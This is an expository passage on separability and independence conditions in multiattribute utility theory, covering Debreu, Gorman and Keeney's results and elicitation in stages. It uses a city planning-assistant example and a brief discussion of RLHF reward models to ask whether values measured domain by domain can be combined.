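# Separability assumptions and whether values elicited in one domain transfer to others

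## What does it mean to learn someone's values one domain at a time?

Separability is the assumption that one part of a person's preferences can be described without reference to the rest. Economists, decision analysts and builders of AI systems all rely on it. They usually measure values one domain at a time, such as health in one study and the environment in another, but they want a single objective that covers them all. Whether the separate measurements determine that objective depends partly on the person's preferences and partly on how the researchers asked.

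Suppose a city uses an AI system as a planning assistant. The transport department surveys residents about road injuries and finds that they would have the city spend up to $200,000 to prevent one serious injury. Months later, the parks department runs a separate survey on wetland and gets a figure of $50,000 per hectare restored. The assistant receives both results. The budget then has room for either a road safety project or a wetland project, but no resident has ever compared preventing an injury with restoring a hectare of wetland.

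| | Road scheme | Wetland scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Effect over the planning period | serious injuries fall from 60 to 48 | wetland grows from 300 to 340 hectares |
| Rate from the survey | $200,000 per injury | $50,000 per hectare |
| Worth at that rate | $2.4 million | $2.0 million |

On these numbers the assistant picks the road scheme, by $400,000. The order would turn over if a hectare were worth more than $60,000.

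The figures are invented, and the example assumes that all the residents agree, which real residents do not. The procedure itself is fairly common. *Valuation of road accidents and casualties* describes the British government's method, which bases the human cost of an injury on what people would pay to avoid pain, grief and suffering. In *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, Keeney (1976) proposed formal models of people's preferences for disputes that set money against nature. He noted that one group might give up all the fish in a stream for an additional 1,000-megawatt power plant, while another group would refuse to lose one percent of them.

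Serious injuries, hectares of wetland and dollars are *attributes*, measurable ways in which outcomes differ. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, defines an attribute as a scale for measuring how far an objective has been achieved. An *outcome* gives a level for every attribute, such as 48 injuries, 300 hectares and $1.5 million spent. A *domain* is a group of attributes, or a kind of situation, that someone asks people about as a unit, separately from everything else. Road safety is one domain and wetland another, with money appearing in both. The boundary between them follows the city's departments and may not match any boundary in the residents' thinking. *Elicitation* is finding out what people value by asking them or watching them choose. The two departments elicited *trade-offs*, meaning how much of one attribute a person would give up for a given amount of another.

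### Rankings, scales and rewards

The least that anyone can learn about a person's preferences is an order. A *value function* records it by giving each certain outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. (The term is an unlucky one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that in reinforcement learning a "value" is an estimate of future reward, while in discussions of AI alignment it is a moral principle. Neither is meant here.)

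Numbers that record only the order of someone's preferences carry no information about the distance between them. If a resident prefers 400 hectares to 340 and 340 to 300, then 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Averages of such numbers are therefore meaningless, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows with an example. Suppose one gamble offers even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another offers even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first gamble looks better because it averages 3 and the second averages 2.5. But changing the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order and raises the second gamble's average to 5, which makes the second look better.

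A *utility function* is a numerical scale whose averages do mean something: a person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. The usual way to build one is a question called the standard gamble. An interviewer offers a resident 340 hectares for certain, or else a gamble in which the wetland grows to 400 hectares with probability *p* and stays at 300 with probability 1 − *p*. The interviewer varies *p* until the resident no longer minds which she gets. Say this happens at *p* = 0.5. Give the worst level, 300 hectares, a utility of 0 and the best, 400, a utility of 1. The certain option must then have the same utility as the gamble:

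u(340) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

For this resident, 340 hectares is halfway between 300 and 400 in utility, though only four tenths of the way in area. The gamble averages 350 hectares, so the resident gives up ten expected hectares for certainty. Keeney expected most people to be similarly cautious about fish, preferring to lose half the fish in a stream for certain rather than face an equal chance of losing all or none. Health economists use a starker version of the question. In *Standard gamble* (2016), a glossary entry from the York Health Economics Consortium (YHEC), the certain option is some number of years in a given state of health, and the gamble is between full health for the same period and immediate death.

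The zero and unit of such a scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. If u represents someone's preferences, so does any u′ = a·u + b with a positive. These changes preserve the relative size of steps within the scale. For this resident, going from 300 to 340 hectares is as big an improvement as going from 340 to 400, whatever numbers an analyst assigns to the ends. But we can't infer from this how either step compares with a step on another scale.

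The AI counterpart is the *reward function*, the numerical objective that a system is trained or programmed to pursue. In reinforcement learning, as Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, a system uses noisy data to learn a way of acting that approximately maximises long-term reward. For many tasks nobody can write the reward down. Developers then show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and train a *reward model* to predict the answers. The standard formula, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives, is

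P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where x is the input, y₁ and y₂ are two outputs, r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 1 in score predicts that people choose the better output about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Only the gap enters. Adding 10 to every score for one particular input would change no prediction at all, so the comparisons do not settle how a score for one input relates to a score for another. They do fix a unit of sorts, namely how reliably people pick one output over the other. Some early projects also had people mark how strongly they preferred an output, on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that the developers still reduced those marks to a plain "this one or that one" before training.

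### Why anyone asks in pieces

Suppose the city tracked ten attributes, each at five levels. There would be 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible outcomes, and a resident who judged one every minute, day and night, would need more than eighteen years to judge them all. The number of outcomes grows exponentially with the number of attributes. For this reason, *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) calls direct assessment infeasible in most practical applications.

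Asking about one attribute at a time requires far fewer numbers, provided that the preferences meet certain independence conditions. In the simplest cases, according to Keeney, an analyst needs one utility function and one *scaling constant* for each attribute. The scaling constant converts the attribute's own scale into units of the overall scale. For the ten-attribute city, the top and bottom levels of each attribute get 1 and 0 by convention, which leaves three levels in between. The analyst therefore needs thirty standard gambles and ten scaling constants, or forty numbers instead of nearly ten million. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) uses the usual terms, *local* for questions confined to one attribute and *global* for questions about whole outcomes.

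Values are also learned one domain at a time because people find it hard to compare options that differ in many ways at once. In *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013) give the example of a computer buyer, who can easily compare two machines that differ only in brand but struggles when they also differ in processor, disk, screen, memory and price. People may well answer questions of the harder kind carelessly. Similarly, in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025) limited most of their polls on public budgets to three spending areas to lighten the burden on participants.

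There are also more mundane reasons for studying one domain at a time. A transport department has no mandate to ask about wetlands, and reusing existing studies is cheap. People also often make decisions one at a time, a habit psychologists call narrow bracketing, so a questionnaire about a single domain feels natural to respondents.

### Three ways the assembly can fail

**The values interact.** Suppose residents would give $50,000 for a hectare of wetland while the roads injure 60 people, but $70,000 once injuries fall to 48 and money is less urgently needed for safety. Both answers are sincere and settled. The city builds the road scheme, as residents wish. In the next planning period, it must choose between a second road scheme that prevents another 12 injuries, still worth $2.4 million, and the same 40 hectares of wetland. The assistant still uses the $50,000 figure, so it values the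 wetland at $2.0 million and recommends the road scheme again. The residents now value the wetland at $2.8 million and prefer it. The parks department's survey figure was correct when the roads injured 60 people, but it became outdated when injuries fell to 48.

Abdellaoui and Gonzales describe independence as the absence of "synergy" between attributes in the person's preferences. The attributes can still be causally related. If the wetland prevented crashes by keeping floodwater off a highway, that effect would belong in the forecast of injuries. Keeney separates causal effects from preferences by using one model to predict the consequences of each option and another to represent how desirable those consequences are. Residents can have perfectly separable preferences over injuries and hectares even if the two are physically linked, and non-separable preferences even if they are not.

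**The pieces lack a common scale.** In the example, money is the common scale because both departments asked about it. Suppose instead that each had used standard gambles inside its own domain. The wetland scale runs from 0 at 300 hectares to 1 at 400, and the wetland scheme gains 0.5 on it. The injury scale runs from 0 at 60 injuries to 1 at 30, and the road scheme gains 0.4. These gains can't be compared directly, because the length of each scale depends on where the department put the ends. If the whole injury range deserves a weight of 0.6 in the overall scale and the whole wetland range 0.4, the road scheme gains 0.24 overall and the wetland scheme 0.20, so the road scheme is better. With weights of one half each, the road scheme gains 0.20 and the wetland scheme 0.25, so the wetland scheme is better.

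Answers given within either domain fit both pairs of weights equally well. Braziunas and Boutilier conclude that some questions about full outcomes are unavoidable. Separately trained reward models also lack a common scale, though this is harder to see. Their unit is the reliability of people's choices, and people can agree almost unanimously about something trivial. Even rates stated in dollars may not be comparable, for example if the transport department meant money already in the city budget and the parks department meant an addition to each household's tax bill.

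**The answers depend on how the questions are presented.** A resident fills in the wetland questionnaire and writes $50,000. On another day she answers the same question just after one about injured cyclists, and writes $30,000. She knows on both days that the roads injure 60 people, so only the questionnaire differs. Lambert lists similar hazards in the data behind reward models: the visual display of the options influences what people prefer, and judging many examples in a row can shift their preferences, although the training treats each judgment as independent.

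Interaction and the lack of a common scale are problems with the structure of preferences, and both would remain even if the city's residents answered every question with perfect consistency. Answers that shift with the questionnaire are a measurement problem, and they make it unclear which preferences, if any, the city has found. Having more residents answer the same two questionnaires would not solve any of these problems.

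In practice the symptoms can look alike. A resident who lowers her figure after reading about cyclists may have initially assumed that the roads were safe. If so, the second page gave her new information, and the lower figure may simply reflect preferences that interact. To tell the difference, an interviewer would have to state the number of injuries both times and vary only the questionnaire's other topics.

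Philosophers also disagree about how far an option's value can depend on the options beside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports John Broome's view that the desirability of a fully described option cannot vary merely with the alternatives. If the context alters how a person perceives an option, the description should include that context. On this view, "a hectare, considered next to injured cyclists" might be a different option from "a hectare, considered alone", and the resident has not contradicted herself. Larry Temkin, in the same article, gives context a larger role. When someone compares cars, speed may stand out for one pair, safety for the next and beauty for the last, and he sees no reason why the three preferences should be consistent with one another. Broome's remedy protects consistency but makes it harder to assemble an objective, because enough redescription can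 reconcile any two answers. The assistant would then hold one value for hectares on their own and another for hectares beside cyclists, with nothing in a new wetland scheme to indicate which applies.

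## Which independence conditions let separate judgments be combined?

Decision theorists use three main conditions under which a judgment about some attributes holds regardless of the others. From weakest to strongest, they are preferential, utility and additive independence. The stronger conditions allow simpler formulas for combining judgments, but people's preferences violate them more easily. An interviewer can test each condition with a pair of questions.

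### Three conditions and how to test them

A group of attributes is *preferentially independent* of the rest if a person's ranking of sure outcomes that differ only within the group does not depend on the levels at which the other attributes are fixed. To test this for money and wetland, an interviewer asks a resident what she would pay for another hectare with 60 people injured on the roads, and then with 48. The residents who raised their figure from $50,000 to $70,000 fail the test. Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* gives another example of failure. A commuter prefers a car to a bicycle if she has ten gallons of petrol, but prefers the bicycle if she has none, so her preference between vehicles is not independent of fuel.

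The condition is weak for a single attribute. As long as the resident always wants more wetland, wetland alone is preferentially independent of everything else, however much her willingness to pay for it varies. The condition restricts trade-offs only when the group contains at least two attributes.

A group is *utility independent* of the rest if the person's ranking of gambles over the group stays the same at every fixed level of the other attributes. The test repeats the standard gamble. Suppose the resident who was indifferent between 340 hectares for certain and an even chance of 300 or 400 gave that answer with injuries at 60. The interviewer puts the same gamble to her with injuries at 30. If she now wants a 60% chance of the 400 hectares before she will gamble, wetland is not utility independent of injuries. In symbols, a group Y is utility independent of the remaining attributes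 Z when

u(y, z) = f(z) + g(z) · h(y), with g(z) always positive.

Changing z then alters only the zero and unit of the scale for y, which are arbitrary anyway.

Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, describes a cancer patient who cares about consumption and quality of life. At full quality of life he is neutral towards financial risk, so an even chance of $1 million or nothing is worth $500,000 to him. At a fifth of full quality he is more cautious, and by Abbas's formula the same gamble is worth about $409,000 to him. Money is preferentially independent of health for him, because he always prefers more money to less, but it is not utility independent, because his attitude to financial risk depends on his health. Utility independence does imply preferential independence, as Keeney (1976) points out in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping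 Attributes*, because a sure outcome is a gamble with only one possible result.

*Additive independence* is much more demanding. It holds between groups of attributes if the person cares only about the probabilities for each group separately, not about how the groups' levels are paired. To test it with two attributes, the person compares two gambles. The first gives an even chance of the best level of both attributes or the worst level of both. The second gives an even chance of the best level of the first attribute with the worst of the second, or the reverse. Each attribute has a 50% chance of its best level in both gambles, so anyone who prefers one gamble to the other violates the condition.

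*Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013; first presented in 1995) gives an example of a violation involving health and wealth. A person assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being healthy and poor, 1 to being wealthy and ill, and 0 to being poor and ill. If separate coin tosses determine health and wealth, the four outcomes are equally likely and the expected utility is 2. If one toss determines both, so that the person gets both or neither, the expected utility is 2.5. The person therefore prefers the single toss, even though each good is utility independent of the other, since a higher chance of either one is better whether or not the person has the other.

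### Adding up sure outcomes

Suppose a value function is a sum with one term for each attribute:

V = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

If a person's preferences can be represented by an additive value function, every group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest, because the terms for any attributes held fixed appear on both sides of a comparison and cancel. The economist Gerard Debreu proved the converse in 1960, and his result is the main justification for adding separate values. He showed that an additive value function exists if at least three attributes matter, every group of them is preferentially independent of the others (*mutual* preferential independence), and preferences are continuous, which roughly means that a tiny change in an outcome never makes a preference jump. The function is unique, except that an analyst may add a constant to each term and multiply all the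 terms by the same positive number.

With only two attributes the condition is too weak, because the only groups left to test are single attributes. Bergstrom's example is the value function V = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂², which always increases in both attributes. It gives the outcomes (1, 1) and (3, 0) the same value, 3, and it gives (3, 2) and (8, 1) the same value, 17. If some additive function represented these preferences, we could write

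v₁(1) + v₂(1) = v₁(3) + v₂(0)
v₁(3) + v₂(2) = v₁(8) + v₂(1)

and adding the two lines and cancelling would leave v₁(1) + v₂(2) = v₁(8) + v₂(0). The person would have to be indifferent between (1, 2) and (8, 0). But V gives the first 7 and the second 8, so no additive function will do, whatever scales we choose for the two attributes.

With two attributes, an additive representation also requires the *Thomsen condition*: if (a, t) is as good as (b, s), and (b, u) is as good as (c, t), then b and t cancel, so (a, u) is as good as (c, s). Wakker (1988) shows in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* that when both attributes matter, continuity, independence and the Thomsen condition are necessary and sufficient for a continuous additive representation.

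The name comes from geometry. On a graph with one attribute along each axis, we can draw three families of curves: vertical lines, horizontal lines and the person's indifference curves. An additive value function exists if we can stretch the two axes so that the indifference curves become parallel straight lines. G. Thomsen proved a theorem about when three families of curves can be straightened this way. *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 2013, a reissue of the 1960 paper) builds on that theorem.

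Why does a third attribute remove the need for the extra condition? Because it can serve as a measuring rod for the other two. Start from the two indifferences in the Thomsen condition, with the third attribute at some level z. Find a level z′ such that going from z to z′ exactly makes up for going from a to b in the first attribute. (Continuity ensures that there is one, if the third attribute has enough range.) Then each outcome in this chain is as good as the next:

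(a, u, z) ~ (b, u, z′) ~ (c, t, z′) ~ (c, s, z)

The first link holds by the choice of z′, since the trade-off between the first and third attributes does not depend on the second. The middle link is the given indifference between (b, u) and (c, t), which holds at any level of the third attribute. For the last link, (b, t, z′) is as good as (a, t, z), which is as good as (b, s, z). So (t, z′) is as good as (s, z) when the first attribute is at b, and therefore also when it is at c, since the trade-off between the second and third attributes does not depend on the first. The two ends of the chain are therefore equally good, which is the conclusion of the Thomsen condition. Each link uses the independence of a different pair of attributes.

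An analyst can then construct the scales directly by taking some step in wetland as the unit and finding the change in injuries that exactly offsets it, then the next change that offsets another such step, and so on. The Thomsen condition guarantees that steps marked off at one level of wetland are still equal at another. Continuity lets the analyst divide steps into halves and quarters, and so complete the scale.

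The theorem's other assumptions also restrict which preferences it covers. A resident might refuse to accept one more injury for any amount of wetland, and consider wetland only to break ties. Her ranking of either attribute never depends on the other, and the same would be true of every group of attributes in a longer list of strict priorities. But if injuries and wetland both vary continuously, no numerical value function can represent her preferences, and the theorem's continuity assumption excludes them. Dyer (2016), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory (MAUT)*, uses an alternative set of technical conditions that includes an "Archimedean" property. This also excludes her preferences, because it does not allow one difference in value to be infinitely larger than another. Wakker warns that continuity has no observable consequences on its own but may acquire some in combination with the other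 conditions, and that it is usually unclear what they are. Considering only finitely many levels of each attribute does not remove the difficulty, because the exact conditions for that case form an infinite list.

Bergstrom's definition also assumes that every level of one group is possible alongside every level of the others. If a city can restore wetland only by closing a road, some of the comparisons in the proof would involve outcomes that could never occur. John Broome says in *The Separability Theorems* (2017) that the published proofs depend on an assumption about the field of alternatives that may be objectionable in some contexts.

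### How few checks are enough

Ten attributes form 1,022 groups, excluding the empty group and the whole set, which is too many to test with any resident. The economist W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that testing every group is unnecessary. According to Keeney's summary of the theorem, if two groups overlap, neither contains the other, and each is preferentially independent of everything outside it, then so are their union, their intersection, the part of each group outside the other, and those two parts combined.

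The last item is surprising. Suppose the city adds a fourth attribute, commuting time, to its three. The transport department establishes that trade-offs between money and injuries do not depend on wetland or commuting time. The parks department establishes that trade-offs between money and wetland do not depend on injuries or commuting time. Both pairs include money, so by Gorman's theorem, trade-offs between injuries and wetland do not depend on money or commuting time, even though neither department asked anyone to compare injuries with wetland.

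The idea of the proof is to write the same value function in two ways. Hold commuting time fixed, and let x₁ be injuries, x₂ money and x₃ wetland. Independence of the first group means that injuries and money affect the total only through some joint score f, and independence of the second means the same for money and wetland and a score g. So

F(f(x₁, x₂), x₃) = G(x₁, g(x₂, x₃))

This has the form of the associative law, (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). If the functions are continuous and strictly increasing, every solution is addition on suitably stretched scales. In a sum of three terms, every pair is independent of the third.

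An analyst can apply the result repeatedly, checking the first of the ten attributes with the second, the second with the third, and so on up to the ninth with the tenth. Each pair overlaps the one before, so if all nine checks pass, the other 1,013 must pass too. Keeney suggests that overlapping groups may also arise when an analyst arranges the attributes in a grid, where every row crosses every column. Each column is a time period, and each row is a feature such as cost or pollution.

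Gorman's theorem requires a strict reading of independence, on which an improvement within a group always improves the whole. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples in which the theorem fails under a looser reading, which allows an improvement to sometimes make no difference. For example, a resident might stop caring about wetland altogether once injuries pass some threshold.

### Combining scales for gambles

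Debreu's and Gorman's results concern sure outcomes. For gambles the central results are Keeney's, and the two-attribute case in Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, shows how they work. Let each of X and Y be utility independent of the other, and set the utility of the reference outcome (x₀, y₀) at zero. Because X is utility independent of Y, the utility function at any y is a stretched and shifted copy of the one at y₀:

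u(x, y) = f₁(y) · u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y)

and because Y is utility independent of X,

u(x, y) = f₂(x) · u(x₀, y) + u(x, y₀)

Setting the right-hand sides equal and rearranging gives

(f₁(y) − 1) / u(x₀, y) = (f₂(x) − 1) / u(x, y₀)

The left side contains only y and the right side only x. Since x and y can vary separately, both sides must equal some constant k. Substituting back,

u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y) + k · u(x, y₀) · u(x₀, y)

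So the whole two-attribute function comes down to two single-attribute functions, put on a consistent scale, and one number for their interaction.

With more attributes, the result depends on how much independence there is. Suppose first that each attribute alone is utility independent of the others. Then u has the *multilinear* form, which for three attributes, each with its own utility function running from 0 to 1, is

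u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₃ + k₁₂u₁u₂ + k₁₃u₁u₃ + k₂₃u₂u₃ + k₁₂₃u₁u₂u₃

Each group of attributes has its own constant. Ten attributes would need 1,023 constants, though one of them follows from giving the best outcome a utility of 1. The single-attribute judgments are all usable, but the number of constants needed to combine them grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

If instead every group of attributes is utility independent of the rest (*mutual* utility independence), one constant K accounts for all the interactions:

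1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ)

or else u is simply the sum of the kᵢuᵢ, which is the case K = 0. Multiplying out the brackets shows what has happened to the extra constants. The one for attributes 1 and 2 is now Kk₁k₂, the one for all of the first three is K²k₁k₂k₃, and so on. Setting every uᵢ to 1 gives an equation for K in terms of the scaling constants kᵢ, which an interviewer has to elicit by other means.

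Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) also derives the multiplicative or additive form without requiring an analyst to test every group of attributes. It needs only as many assumptions as there are attributes, and each concerns either trade-offs between two attributes or gambles over one. For ten attributes, it is enough to establish that one is utility independent of the rest and that its trade-offs with each of the other nine do not depend on the remaining eight. Keeney applied the method to a six-attribute decision about Mexico City's airports. Keeney's *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (1971) discusses using such a formula as an approximation when the conditions do not hold exactly.

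A small case shows how far utility independence falls short of additive independence. Take two attributes with k₁ = k₂ = 0.4. With both at their best,

1 + K = (1 + 0.4K)² = 1 + 0.8K + 0.16K²

so 0.2K = 0.16K², and the non-zero solution is K = 1.25. The utility function is therefore

u = 0.4u₁ + 0.4u₂ + 0.2u₁u₂

Utility independence holds. With the second attribute fixed, u is a constant plus (0.4 + 0.2u₂) times u₁, and since that multiplier is positive, the ranking of gambles over the first attribute is the same at every level of the second. But consider the test for additive independence:

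| Gamble (even chances) | Utilities of the two outcomes | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| both best, or both worst | 1 and 0 | 0.5 |
| best and worst, or worst and best | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 |

This person prefers to have the good results together, so additive independence fails. Someone with k₁ = k₂ = 0.6 has u = 0.6u₁ + 0.6u₂ − 0.2u₁u₂ and prefers the second gamble, because it guarantees one good result. The first gamble is still worth 0.5 to this person, but the second is worth 0.6. Someone with k₁ = k₂ = 0.5 has no interaction term and is indifferent between the two gambles. If these three people share the same u₁ and u₂, they give identical answers to every question about gambles on one attribute at a time.

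All three also have additive value functions for *sure* outcomes. Taking the logarithm of the first one's multiplicative formula gives ln(1 + 0.5u₁) + ln(1 + 0.5u₂), which ranks sure outcomes exactly as u does. Adding scores can therefore rank known results correctly but risky projects incorrectly. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015) describes all the utility functions that fit an additive ranking of sure outcomes and increase in each attribute when the others are at their best. Each of these functions combines one utility function per attribute using a "generating function", and a person's ranking of sure outcomes does not determine which generating function applies to them.

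The multiplicative formula can also fail badly outside the range in which people answered questions. In the first person's utility function, the multiplier 0.4 + 0.2u₂ turns negative when u₂ drops below −2, meaning the second attribute is more than two full scale-lengths below the "worst" level in the interview. Below that point, the formula counts improvements in the first attribute as losses. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* shows more generally that if utility has no upper or lower limit, either preferences over some attributes reverse somewhere or the additive form must hold.

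### From attributes to whole domains

A domain is a group of attributes, so much of this carries over directly. If road safety is separable from everything else, road outcomes have a score of their own, v₁, and affect overall value only through that score. Bergstrom's proof is short. Fix all the other attributes at any level you like and let v₁ be the overall value of each road outcome there. Separability guarantees that any other level would have put the road outcomes in the same order. If every domain is separable from the rest, then

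V = F(v₁, v₂, …, vₘ)

where F goes up whenever one of the scores goes up and the others stay put. That is all the condition says about F, the aggregator.

Being able to judge each domain independently of the other does not settle how the two judgments combine. Suppose that scores in two domains are positive, and that one resident's overall value is v₁ + v₂ while another's is v₁ × v₂. With the second domain held fixed, they agree on every comparison within the first, because both totals rise with v₁. They agree even about gambles within that domain, since the product is then just v₁ times a positive constant. But if they must choose between (9, 1) and (4, 4), the first resident prefers (9, 1), with a sum of 10 against 8, and the second prefers (4, 4), with a product of 16 against 9. Questions confined to one domain could not have predicted this disagreement, however many were asked.

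The second resident's preferences over sure outcomes are also additive, because the logarithm of v₁ × v₂ is ln v₁ + ln v₂. The two residents differ over *which* scores to add. We can't tell from rankings within a domain whether to add v₁ or ln v₁. Gambles within the domain don't help either, because the utility scale they fix is the same for both residents.

Other aggregators cannot be repaired this way. Suppose there are three domains and overall value is v₁ + v₂ × v₃, again with positive scores. Each domain on its own is separable. But when v₃ is 1, a point in the second domain is worth one point in the first, and when v₃ is 5, it is worth five. The trade-off between the first two domains therefore depends on the third, and no relabelling of the scores can change that.

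For F to be additive over sure outcomes, every domain and every combination of domains must be separable from the rest. With three or more domains that matter, this and continuity are enough by Debreu's theorem, and by Gorman's theorem it is sufficient to check separability for a chain of overlapping pairs. With two domains, the Thomsen condition must hold between the domain scores. If the choice involves risk and F is to add utilities, the domains must also be additively independent. Each of these conditions involves more than one domain, so the transport and parks departments could not check them by working separately. Even when the conditions hold, they guarantee only that suitable scores exist, not that the departments' own numbers are those scores.

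In *Separability*, Weirich (2015) raises a different worry, that a judgment made in isolation may not be about the same thing as one made in context. He describes a diner who finds that two dashes of pepper taste better than one on both a carrot salad and a beet salad. The ranking does not depend on the salad, so pepper passes the usual test of independence. But less pepper tastes better than more when it is eaten alone, so asking the diner about pepper by itself would produce a firm but misleading answer. Weirich therefore defines separability as agreement between the ranking of the part and the ranking of wholes that contain it. For the city, this means that a resident's answers have to be the same with injuries at 60 and at 48, and that both have to match what she writes on a questionnaire that never mentions roads.

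### When groups of attributes overlap

Full additive independence is a lot to ask, and utility independence still allows for interactions that make calculation awkward. Bacchus and Grove, who wanted utility functions that computers could handle easily, looked at conditions in between. Two groups of attributes X and Y are *conditionally additively independent* given the remaining attributes Z if they are additively independent whenever Z is fixed. The utility function then splits into two parts that share Z:

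u = f(X, Z) + g(Z, Y)

The two city surveys fit this pattern well, because money appears in both. Once a resident knows how much money is left, she might not care whether good news about the roads coincides with good news about the wetland. Her utility function would then be f(injuries, money) + g(wetland, money). Both functions can vary with money in any way, so the value of a hectare can depend on how much money is left, but it cannot depend directly on the number of injuries.

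Bacchus and Grove represent such conditions with a graph. Each attribute is a point, and a line joins two points if the person cares how the levels of those two attributes are paired even when everything else is fixed. They prove that every utility function has a graph that captures its conditional additive independencies exactly, and that the function is a sum with one term for each set of points that are all joined to one another and can't be extended by adding another point. If money is joined to each of the city's other nine attributes and there are no other lines, the sum has nine terms of two attributes each. With five levels per attribute, each term needs a table of 25 entries, for a total of 225 numbers instead of nearly ten million.

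Some simple functions slip through this net. If u = f(x, y) + g(y, z) + h(x, z), all three points are joined, and the graph suggests no simplification. *Generalized additive independence* covers this case. Take any groups of attributes Z₁, …, Zₖ that between them include every attribute, and let them overlap as they please. They are generalized additively independent if the person is indifferent between any two gambles that give each group the same probabilities. Bacchus and Grove show that this holds exactly when

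u = f₁(Z₁) + f₂(Z₂) + … + fₖ(Zₖ)

The proof treats each group as a single large attribute. An attribute shared by several groups must have the same level in each, so only some combinations of these large attributes are possible, but a theorem by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn extends the ordinary additive result to such restricted sets.

A choice between two gambles can test whether a utility function needs only terms for single items and pairs. Suppose a traveller may or may not get a passport, a visa and a ticket. One gamble gives equal chances to the four outcomes in which she gets none of them or exactly two. The other gives equal chances to the four in which she gets exactly one or all three. For any two documents, both gambles give the same chances of getting both, neither, only the first or only the second. She would therefore be indifferent if her utility function needed only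 terms for single documents and pairs. But she can travel only with all three, which only the second gamble can give her, so she prefers it. Her utility function needs a term for all three documents together.

Bacchus and Grove think it unreasonable to try to discover a generalized independence directly, and expect analysts to build one from simpler conditions. In the sum f(injuries, money) + g(wetland, money), an analyst can add any function of money to f and subtract the same function from g without changing any preferences. The transport department's f therefore does not measure what road outcomes and money are worth by themselves. If each department puts the full value of money into its own function, the sum counts the money twice.

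## What must still be asked across domains when the conditions hold?

Suppose the residents pass every independence test, and their overall utility is a sum over two domains:

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂

Each domain's own scale runs from 0 to 1, and k₁ and k₂ are the scaling constants. Option A scores 0.9 in the first domain and 0.2 in the second, while option B scores 0.4 and 0.6. A resident prefers A if

0.9k₁ + 0.2k₂ > 0.4k₁ + 0.6k₂

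which comes down to k₁/k₂ > 0.8. Someone with constants of 0.5 and 0.5 therefore prefers A, and someone with 0.4 and 0.6 prefers B. No question about either domain alone would tell these two people apart, because when only the first domain varies, the second domain's term cancels and k₁ multiplies everything that is left.

### Local questions first, then global ones

Braziunas and Boutilier divide elicitation into two stages. In the simplest case, where the attributes are additively independent, the local stage consists of standard gambles between each attribute's best and worst levels, called its *anchors*. The earlier gamble about 340 hectares is an example. It doesn't need to mention injuries, because the resident's answer would be the same at any number of injuries.

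In the global stage, the interviewer picks a default outcome, usually the worst one, which here is 60 injuries and 300 hectares. The interviewer then asks about a complete outcome with one attribute at its best and everything else at the default. Would the resident rather have 30 injuries and 300 hectares for certain, or a gamble that gives 30 injuries and 400 hectares with probability *p*, and 60 injuries and 300 hectares otherwise? If she is indifferent at *p* = 0.6, the certain outcome has a utility of 0.6. Wetland contributes nothing to it, so 0.6 is the scaling constant for injuries. A matching question about 60 injuries and 400 hectares gives the constant for wetland.

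In an additive model the constants add up to 1, so she should answer 0.4 to the wetland question. It is still worth asking, because an answer of 0.3 would bring the sum to only 0.9, which would suggest either that the two attributes interact or that she answered carelessly. Someone who answers 0.4 to both questions has the constants that gave K = 1.25 in the multiplicative formula, and prefers to have the good results together.

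The global stage takes one question per attribute when the default is the worst outcome. It takes two with any other default, because the outcome with an attribute at its worst no longer automatically has a utility of zero, so the interviewer must ask about it too.

Braziunas and Boutilier hold that questions about full outcomes are unavoidable because local answers leave each attribute with its own zero and unit. Taken literally, this is slightly too strong for an additive model. The resident could compare 12 fewer injuries with 40 more hectares while everything else stays fixed at levels the interviewer never specifies, and her answer would still constrain the ratio of the two constants. But she must compare something in one domain with something in the other. Avoiding full outcomes matters in practice because people have trouble taking in more than five or six attributes at once, according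 to research cited in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*.

### When the groups overlap

The local stage is harder if the attributes fall into overlapping groups, as in f(injuries, money) + g(wetland, money), because a function of money can be added to f and subtracted from g without changing the total. In an example from Braziunas and Boutilier, such a shift changes one term's values for two combinations of levels from 10 and 5 to 5 and 10. There is therefore no single f to ask a resident about.

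Their solution is to hold certain other attributes at their default levels during the local questions. These attributes, called the *conditioning set*, are the ones outside the group that share another group with one of its members. For questions about injuries and money, the conditioning set is wetland, because wetland appears with money in g. The interviewer would say "assume 300 hectares" and then offer gambles over injuries and money as usual. If the city also tracked library opening hours, in a group of their own, the interviewer wouldn't need to mention them.

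The analyst then puts the pieces together without counting money twice:

u(injuries, money, wetland) = u(injuries, money, 300 hectares) + u(60 injuries, money, wetland) − u(60 injuries, money, 300 hectares)

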